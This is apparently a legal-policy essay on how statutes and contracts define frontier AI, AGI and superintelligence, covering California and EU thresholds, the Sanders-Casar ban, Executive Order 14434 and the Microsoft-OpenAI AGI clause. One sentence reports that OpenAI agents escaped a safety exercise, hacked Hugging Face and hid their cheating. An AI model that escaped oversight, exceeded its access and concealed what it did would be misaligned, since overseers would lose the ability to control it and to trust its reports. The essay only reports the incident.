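Drafters can, however, decide which companies a law covers separately from what it regulates. Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball and Ramakrishnan, identify frontier AI by its performance but want auditors to examine the whole organisation, since a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. SB 53 works similarly. A single training run is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and large frontier developers must report on the risks of using their models internally.

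### Training cost and number of users

The last version of SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, based on average cloud prices when training began. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, takes about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. At $1, it costs $69 million, and the model would have been exempt. Requiring a model to pass both tests therefore excludes more models as computing gets cheaper, however capable they are. SB 3444 in Illinois covered models that met either its compute test or its cost test, so a low training cost could not exempt a model that met the compute test.

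The cost also depends on what a company counts. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, assuming its chips rented for $2 an hour each. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A statute with a cost threshold has to specify whether to count that work, and whether a company that owns its chips should use the price it paid or the market rent. Bommasani and colleagues prefer compute thresholds to cost thresholds because costs are hard to compare between developers.

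The EU already applies a user threshold to AI through a different law, the Digital Services Act. This online safety law imposes stricter duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function alone, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI must assess the service's risks, including those to children, mental health and elections, and have an outside auditor examine it every year. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue. If ChatGPT stayed below 45 million users for a year, the Commission could remove the designation.

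The Commission first had to fit ChatGPT into a law about platforms and search engines, which was harder than counting its users. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission considered ChatGPT a hybrid service because it answers questions partly by searching the web. An equally popular chatbot without web search might not have qualified on that reasoning. The user threshold applies to a service and not to the model behind it, so people who use an OpenAI model through another company's product presumably do not count as ChatGPT users.

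Thresholds based on user numbers suit harms that grow with use, such as a chatbot's effects on teenagers. They work badly for misuse, because one user is enough to make a pathogen. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, often do not know how many users they have.

### When each threshold can be measured

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself or its impact. The table's timing for company revenue is based on SB 53, which uses the preceding year's revenue.

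| What the law measures | Example | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check? | What it captures best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $500 million in revenue | Before training | Usually, from audited accounts | Ability to pay for compliance |
| Cost | 10^26 operations | Before training, as an estimate | Partly, through those who run the computing facilities | Resources, and roughly capability |
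| Model | Results on cyberattack tests | After training | Yes, if they can repeat the tests | Potential for misuse |
| Impact | 45 million users | After release | Sometimes, but rarely for open models | Harm from widespread use |

The duties a threshold can sensibly trigger depend on when a company crosses it. If a company does not know that a law covers it until it reaches 45 million users, the law cannot sensibly require records of how the company chose its training data, but it can require an audit or a risk assessment at that point.

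Outside checks matter because companies that decide whether a law applies to them may decide that it does not. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but lets them judge whether their tools are covered. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but people outside the companies could not tell.

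Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose the measure closest to the law's purpose, and to allow for changing both the measure and its threshold. They recommend against using compute alone, except perhaps as a first filter. Three months after their report, the legislature passed SB 53, which uses compute alone to define a frontier model.

### Three developers under four tests

An example with three hypothetical developers shows how much the choice between capability and company size matters. In capability tests, B's model equals the best on the market, A's is eight months behind, and C's is eighteen months behind.

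| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue | $400 million | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer with lighter duties | Not a frontier developer | Large frontier developer with all duties |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk, with a weak case for rebuttal | Presumed to have systemic risk, with almost no case for rebuttal | Presumed to have systemic risk, with a better case for rebuttal |
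| Relative test: matches the best | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Relative test: no more than a year behind | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

California puts its heaviest duties on C, which has the weakest model, and none of its frontier duties on B, which has the strongest. If A's yearly revenue rose by $101 million, it would become a large frontier developer the following January without any new training.

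There is a reasonable case for covering C, as California does. A company that can pay for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $3 billion a year may well catch up with its next model, and by then it will already have a safety framework and a way to report incidents. There is no similar case for leaving out B, which has the money to comply and a model as capable as any on the market.

The EU covers all three because its compute threshold is much lower. B would stay covered even if it had trained its model with 5 × 10^24 operations, since the capability test in Article 51 would still apply. C has the best chance of leaving the class, but the Commission would count its compute, which is twenty times the European threshold, against it. C would need benchmark results to support its claim of being eighteen months behind, and the Commission would have to judge whether C had tried to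 get the best performance out of its model.

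## Writing AGI or superintelligence into law

Capability tests usually compare a model with other models or check it against a list of dangerous tasks, but a law about AGI or superintelligence compares AI with people. Its drafter therefore has to decide which people to compare it with, on which tasks, and how to measure the result. Researchers' choices on these points have given very different answers about the same model.

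### Research definitions a drafter could borrow

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. A general system is "emerging" AGI if it equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person, "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and "virtuoso" at the 99th. A general system that outperforms everyone is artificial superintelligence. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI, so a statute that adopted its definition of AGI without naming a level would have covered ChatGPT from the start.

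A system has to reach a given level on most non-physical tasks, but the researchers did not fix the list of tasks. If a developer picks 100 tasks and its model reaches the median on 55 of them, the model is competent AGI. If a regulator then adds 20 harder tasks and the model reaches the median on only five of those, its total is 60 of 120, which is exactly half, and it no longer qualifies.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics and the storage of long-term memories, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. A single number would be easier to write into a statute than a set of levels, but a high total can hide a missing ability. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories,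 and a later model could reach 90% while still forgetting everything between conversations. A drafter who set the threshold at 90% would have to decide whether such a model should count as AGI.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, has a narrower test, which measures how efficiently a system learns tasks it has not seen before. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a system must work out the rules and goals of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, while the best AI model initially scored about 0.5%. On 3 September the Foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that Astra had scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The Foundation said it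 was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

If a statute had defined AGI as a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's legal status would have depended on its harness, the software used to run the model on the test. A drafter who names a test therefore has to say whether the law covers the model with standard software or with the best software anyone can build for it. Even a perfect score would show only that a system learns unfamiliar games as well as people do, which is weak evidence that it could run a laboratory or a company.

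### The Sanders and Casar bill, clause by clause

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a criminal ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. They announced the proposal on 3 September without releasing the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled the bill on 23 September, still without a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

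*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of a proposal by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. A system is superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to have such capabilities. It is also superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who developed or deployed such a system could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves them.

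The part about cognitive performance is much broader than the usual research meaning of superintelligence. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" people in "virtually all domains of interest". Sanders and Casar's summary does not require a large margin over people or coverage of nearly all domains. It is closer to the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which also covers systems that match people.

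Accounts differ on whether the bill covers systems that only match people. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other news organisations, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, used "surpass". These may be paraphrases, or the sponsors may have changed the wording after 3 September. If a system equals professionals at 30 of 40 office tasks and beats them at the other ten, all 40 tasks count against the developer under "match or exceed", but only ten do if the system must exceed people.

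The other words in the summary leave as much room for argument.

| Words in the summary | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "human cognitive performance" | The best specialists in each field | A typical adult |
| "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Nearly all mental work | Several dozen common tasks |
| "can easily be modified" | A change of settings or software | Any fine-tuning that a well-funded company could do |
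| "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" | Success at every stage of a realistic test | The separate skills that a takeover would need |

### Whether today's models are already covered

Under the broad readings, a prosecutor could make a serious case that the leading models of 2026 already qualify. They write, translate, program and answer examination questions better than a typical adult, and OpenAI's o1 outscored experts on very hard science questions in 2024. The wording about easy modification would also help the prosecutor, because changing a harness is probably an easy modification. Astra's 99.9% would then be the relevant ARC-AGI-3 score even if OpenAI sold the model only with a simpler harness.

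The case fails under the narrow readings because no model matches the best lawyers, surgeons and engineers across nearly all the mental work they do. Astra's score of 62.7% on the standard harness also makes it hard to argue that it matches people at every kind of learning.

The proposal's structure supports the narrow reading. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently but pause advanced AI only until the new department has rules in place. If the most advanced models already counted as superintelligence, little would be left to pause and then approve. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A judge could conclude from this structure that Congress meant something well beyond the models already on sale.

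The answer would affect existing systems as well as future projects, because the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish someone for training a model before the ban became law, but a company that kept selling the model afterwards could be punished for deploying it.

The disempowerment definition is harder to apply. Nobody can safely run a complete test of whether a system could disempower humanity, so experts would have to test its skills at hacking, persuasion, raising money and long-term planning, then argue about whether those skills together would be enough. The summary's example of disempowerment, "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", could also broaden the definition, since a system that writes effective propaganda might undermine a government without disempowering anyone else. A court would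 probably read the example as limited by the words before it, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting "undermining".

According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Today's models probably meet at least one of these descriptions. Axios reported that OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise in July 2026, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to hide their cheating, which is deception in the ordinary sense. Unless the bill sets a minimum level of deception or requires several characteristics together, the list of precursors could ban more systems than the definition of superintelligence does.

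The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press. Some employees at AI companies have endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### Banning the outcome or its precursors

A legal definition can fail because it applies too late, as well as because it is vague. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes this its main argument. The 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, by a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, objects to defining a ban as covering any AI that could cause human extinction. If a system is illegal because of its outcome, nobody can prove a violation until that outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce the law.

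The lawyer expects a ban on AGI to resemble the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which stops companies from selling or using certain systems but not from developing them, and which regulators enforce with fines. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying just on the legal side of evasion while achieving, the lawyer guesses, perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. The lawyer thinks society can survive this in tax but not in a ban meant to prevent extinction. The Sanders and Casar bill avoids part of this criticism because it covers development, includes prison sentences and applies to what a system can do, not what it has done.

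The lawyer's alternative is to ban measurable precursors, as nuclear agreements do. The post's examples are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, the lawyer suggests a system's abilities to copy itself without help, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically, as illustrations rather than formal proposals. A company whose system crossed one of these lines would be liable even if the company did not intend this and no one had yet been hurt.

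The nuclear comparison is looser than the post suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but does not define a nuclear weapon. The treaty has worked fairly well, partly because everyone recognises a nuclear weapon. Governments could not rely on the same agreement about superintelligence, since experts disagree about whether AGI already exists.

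One commenter on the post pointed out that many proposals already use measurable inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, propose in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips without oversight. The lawyer conceded that the original claim about proposed bans had been too broad. Another commenter argued that waiting for a precise definition uses up the time available for a ban, and that companies opposed to a ban may gain influence in the meantime. On this view, legislators should start with a definition they know is too broad and narrow it as understanding improves.

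The commenter's preference makes sense if missing a dangerous system could be catastrophic and wrongly banning a safe one only costs money. But people who endangered nobody can go to prison under an overly broad criminal law, so precision matters more there than in a transparency law, where the harm is unnecessary paperwork.

A precise definition also helps only if it describes the right thing. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. The lawyer held that this list, despite any flaws, made the ban legible as law. Another commenter argued that many of the listed features had more to do with a rifle's military appearance than with its power, and that some ordinary hunting rifles were more dangerous. Both are right, and the main difficulty with precursors is the same. A drafter can specify "copies itself to another computer" exactly,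 but a harmless backup program does that too.

Defining a system by its measured abilities also creates statistical problems. Suppose a law bans any system that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there in at least five of 100 supervised trials. A system that succeeds 8% of the time should be illegal, but by chance it would succeed four times or fewer, and so pass, in about one in eleven batches of 100 trials. A developer that could run ten batches and submit only one would have roughly a 60% chance of getting a batch that passed. To prevent this, the law would have to require the developer to report every batch, or let the regulator run the trials.

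A control on inputs avoids some of these problems because an official can count chips without testing a model. But the commenter who criticised the weapons ban also doubted that AI has a bottleneck like fissile material. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in 2024, university researchers took about four months to add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. A cap on compute could prevent superintelligence if building it requires a vast training run, but would probably fail if it comes from a cheap improvement in methods. In that case, a ban on abilities might apply only after the system existed.

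The commenter would add a general prohibition to the list to make unforeseen routes to superintelligence illegal too. This closes the gaps between the listed items but brings back the vagueness that the list was supposed to remove. A law can reduce this problem by attaching different consequences to the two parts. Crossing a listed threshold could lead to an immediate halt and a fine, while the general clause could let officials order a pause and reserve prison for people who ignored the order, so that developers would know exactly what conduct was criminal.

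### What a court could do with a vague crime

American courts can declare a federal crime void for vagueness under the Fifth Amendment if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to an Oklahoma law that punished contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Contractors could not tell which of several wages was the current rate or where the locality ended. A ban on systems that match "human" performance across a "broad range" of tasks is unclear in similar ways.

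The disempowerment definition might be more vulnerable. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. A jury deciding whether a system could overthrow human control would also be guessing about an event nobody had seen, though it would have a real system to examine.

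Vague wording does not always invalidate a criminal law. The Supreme Court upheld the criminal part of American antitrust law in *Nash v. United States* (1913), reasoning that people's fate often depends on how well they judge a matter of degree. A defendant whose conduct clearly falls within a law also usually cannot defeat the charge by showing that the law would be unclear for someone else. A company that built a system better than the best specialists at nearly all mental work would therefore gain little by arguing that it is unclear whether "human" means a typical adult.

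Judges can also save a vague criminal law by interpreting it narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a loosely worded fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. A court could similarly limit the ban on superintelligence to systems that clearly outperform the best people in almost every field. The ban would survive, and developers of today's models would not face prosecution under it, but it might then apply only to systems too capable for anyone to control. If the court struck down only the disempowerment definition, the definition based on cognitive performance could remain in force.

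Prosecutors would also have to prove what the defendant knew. *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a man convicted of possessing an unregistered machine gun, a crime that carried up to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun. Unless Congress clearly provided otherwise, a court would probably require similar proof that an engineer knew what the system could do. Knowledge would be easier to prove if an executive had told investors that the company had built AGI.

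This conflicts with the LessWrong lawyer's demand for liability without intent. The post's examples are European fines for poor data security, European product liability and American export controls. But a criminal conviction under the export laws requires a wilful violation. Liability without intent is much easier to defend for fines and orders to stop than for 20 years in prison.

Legislators in Britain have also taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 8 September, reported that bills in both countries sought a ban. British courts would treat the law differently, whatever definition it used, because they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They could read a vague offence narrowly or declare that it violates the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what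 is illegal. Even after such a declaration, the offence would stay in force until Parliament changed it, so careless drafting would be less likely to invalidate the law and more likely to harm defendants.

### Executive Order 14434

While members of Congress were trying to ban superintelligence, President Trump began using the term for AI in general. He told the United Nations on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

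The order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. But the order states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the new ones apply, so the firm advises companies to choose their words carefully when they deal with the government.

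Under the order, "super intelligence" for now means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes that as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. The executive branch's term therefore covers spam filters and programs that recommend films.

This would not by itself change a law that defines superintelligence, as the Sanders and Casar proposal does, because courts use a statute's own definition. The risk is greater for a state law or contract that uses the word without defining it. A defendant could cite federal usage as evidence that the word has no settled meaning, and a prosecutor or business partner could cite it to argue that the word covers almost any software. Parties to a contract can avoid this by defining the word themselves,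 as Microsoft and OpenAI did for AGI.

The order could have a larger effect through a definition that has not yet reached Congress. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislative language defining "Super Intelligence". He also had to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and to suggest matching changes to other statutes. The deadline was 28 November. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, so Kratsios may still have submitted it on time.

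Only Congress can enact the definition. If it adopted one limited to the most capable systems throughout federal law, federal programmes for AI research could stop covering simple machine learning. If it kept the present meaning, a later law imposing duties on "super intelligence" would cover spam filters unless the drafters added a threshold. Kratsios seems unlikely to propose a definition meant to restrict AI. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the United States wanted "permissionless innovation", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

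On the day of the deadline, Trump tried to extend the new term beyond the executive branch. He complained on social media that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial" and wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The SEC regulates securities markets and what companies tell investors, but it has no authority over how a television host describes a technology on air.

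Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained the plan, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The SEC could define the term under one of its statutes and treat similar words as misleading, or its staff could issue guidance and question companies that used the old term. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of the costs to companies.

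It could also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The SEC has lost such a case. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could not make companies state that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A required term could also work against the SEC's efforts to stop companies from exaggerating their technology. In 2024 the agency penalised two investment firms for overstating their use of AI. If a retailer had to tell investors that it uses "super intelligence" to forecast demand, some of them might reasonably assume the system is more advanced than a statistical program. A rule would therefore have to define the term as broadly as the executive order does, and careful companies would print the definition beside it.

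## AGI in company contracts and charters

In 2019, before anyone had a test for AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built AGI. Billions of dollars came to depend on a phrase from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, how to measure the value of work, or who decides. OpenAI also promises in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The Charter does not settle whose estimate would count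 if, for example, the rival put its chance at 60% and OpenAI put it at 30%.

### Who could declare AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 in return for a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it would license "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which repeats the Charter's but replaces the plural "systems" with "a highly autonomous system". The singular could matter if twenty specialised programs together outperformed people at most work. They might satisfy the Charter, but Microsoft could argue that none of them satisfied the contract.

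OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI. A declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to GeekWire. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

The companies added a financial test in 2023, in an unpublished agreement known only through press reports. The Information reported in December 2024, according to a TechCrunch summary quoted by Willison, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder, also relaying The Information, says a system would have to pass both this test and the performance test. It also cites a source who said Microsoft would have access to everything OpenAI developed until 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This conflicts with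 The Information's other account, in which the board could end Microsoft's access early.

The companies published much more about their agreement of October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Three other benefits would end sooner if AGI arrived:

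- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers through its cloud service, Azure
- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case

The announcement tied the payments and the research access to the panel's verification, but described the exclusive rights only as lasting "until" AGI. TechRadar pointed out that neither company had announced who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how the panel would decide.

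This agreement also contained a compute threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute limits well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Although the two companies had their own definition of AGI, they used compute when they needed a limit that engineers could check during development.

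On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced in matching statements that they had amended the agreement. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The April statements do not mention AGI. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They are very likely right, though the full text of the amendment is not public.

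| Agreement | Who decided | Test | What AGI would end | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Nearly the Charter's wording | Microsoft's access to later models | Trial exhibit, company statements, court documents |
| 2023 | Apparently still the board | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Access to later models, though reports conflict | Press reports of an unpublished agreement |
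| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Unpublished | Exclusive rights, revenue payments, access to research methods | Company statements |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Apparently nothing | Company statements that omit AGI |

### Who gained from an early or late declaration

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI could have got out of its licence to Microsoft by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft benefited if it never did. The 2025 terms still gave OpenAI a large financial reason to declare AGI. If it had $50 billion in annual revenue and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, each year without a verified declaration would cost it $10 billion. The panel that had to verify a declaration was a safeguard against one made for this reason.

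OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and it needed Microsoft's consent to become a more conventional company. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit, reports that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital from OpenAI's limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions. A large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025. OpenAI gave up its power to declare AGI on its own in the same agreement that secured Microsoft's support for the restructuring. The documents don't show that Microsoft required this in return for its support, but it was in a strong position to do so.

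Public statements only loosely matched these interests. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term", The Decoder noted. Two months later he agreed to a deal in which payments worth billions depended on the term.

The Reuters commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute almost inevitable because the agreement was opaque and so much money was at stake. The companies avoided one by agreeing that, from April 2026, OpenAI would owe Microsoft the same payments regardless of whether or when it declares AGI.

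### One model under three tests

Suppose OpenAI builds a model that outperforms typical professionals at 90% of office work and can work alone for a week at a time, but cannot do physical work. It earns $15 billion a year in profit.

Whether the model is AGI under the Charter depends on how one counts "most economically valuable work". If office work accounts for 60% of all wages, the model outperforms people at 54% of work by value (0.9 × 60%), which is a majority. If the judge counts hours instead, and office work takes up 45% of them, the figure is about 41% and the model is not AGI. Someone would also have to decide whether working alone for a week is "highly" autonomous. Under the definition, OpenAI's board could have chosen either wages or hours.

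Under the reported profit test, the model would need almost seven years to earn $100 billion. But the test concerned the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have presented a forecast on the day it finished training, and Microsoft would have disputed it. The result also depends on competitors. If a rival released an equally good model and a price war cut OpenAI's profit to $3 billion a year, the same model would need 33 years.

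The $100 billion target may not have been fixed either. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023, discussed at the trial, put the company's target return on its $13 billion investment at $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 on top of inflation. Four such increases would bring it to about $191 billion. It is unclear from press reports whether the AGI test rose with the investors' returns. If it did, a model earning a steady $15 billion a year would never pass, because the target would rise by at least $20 billion a year. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had written in 2019 that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was higher than the value of 90% of public companies and not "terribly constraining", so a test tied to that cap would be very hard to meet.

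The expert panel of October 2025 would have reviewed the model only if OpenAI had declared it to be AGI. Microsoft apparently could not start the process, and neither could the panel. The outcome would then have depended on who was on the panel and on whether the definition still included the profit condition, which the companies did not disclose. A panel that used only the Charter's wording would have faced the same choice between wages and hours as the board, though less money would have depended on its answer.

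### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI, tried to get a court to make that choice. On February 29, 2024, he sued in a California state court, asking for a ruling that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). He withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court on August 5 (Daily Journal).

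In a complaint that HackerNoon reposted, Musk alleged that OpenAI had reached "the threshold of AGI" and had then closed off its technology for private gain. He cited Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of AGI. The word "incomplete" did not help his case, because a contract that applies only once a company has built AGI would probably not apply to an incomplete version of it.

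The case that went to trial, Musk v. Altman, concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI's articles of incorporation give the non-profit's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk argued that OpenAI had breached this charitable trust by turning into a profit-making business with Microsoft's help. A court could decide that claim without deciding whether AGI existed, since a charity can breach its trust before it achieves its purpose.

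In its answer to Musk's suit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This description omits the charter's references to high autonomy and economically valuable work, and read literally it would cover a chess program. OpenAI was summarising its mission for a judge and had no need to be exact, but a party seeking to hold it to a broad definition could quote the sentence in another case.

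Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in January to dismiss Musk's claims. The Information reported that, at the trial that spring, she told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. She said the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

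On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims as filed too late. They found that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives those dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never had to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach.

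The court therefore did not decide what AGI means, whether any OpenAI model qualifies or whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but an appeal on the deadlines would not raise the first two questions.

The AGI condition in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is by far the best documented in any investment or supply deal. Other AI companies may have signed contracts that depend on AGI, but such agreements are seldom public. A 2018 OpenAI term sheet that Altman sent to Musk warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", but it gave nobody a right that depended on AGI.

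### What a lawmaker can take from the clause

A statute that attaches duties to AGI should name the body that decides whether a system qualifies, and the developer should not control when that body acts. The 2025 panel was independent, but OpenAI decided whether it would meet. A developer with that power would never call a meeting if AGI brought duties instead of freeing the company from payments. A regulator, and perhaps the company's own employees, should be able to open a case.

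The statute also needs a test that two honest experts would apply the same way. A definition like the Charter's would have to list the kinds of work that count, choose whether to measure work by wages or hours, specify the level of human performance and state how long a system must work unaided. Profit is a poor substitute for these choices because it depends on prices, competitors and accounting as well as on what a system can do.

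The losing side needs a way to appeal, with deadlines and a rule for what happens in the meantime. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's payments continued until the panel verified AGI, so a slow panel would have benefited Microsoft. In a safety law, the duties should apply while the appeal is pending, as they do when a provider contests the EU's systemic-risk presumption. The Musk case is also a reason to specify who may sue and when the time limit starts. A limit that runs from a secret decision inside a company could expire before any outsider knew of the decision.

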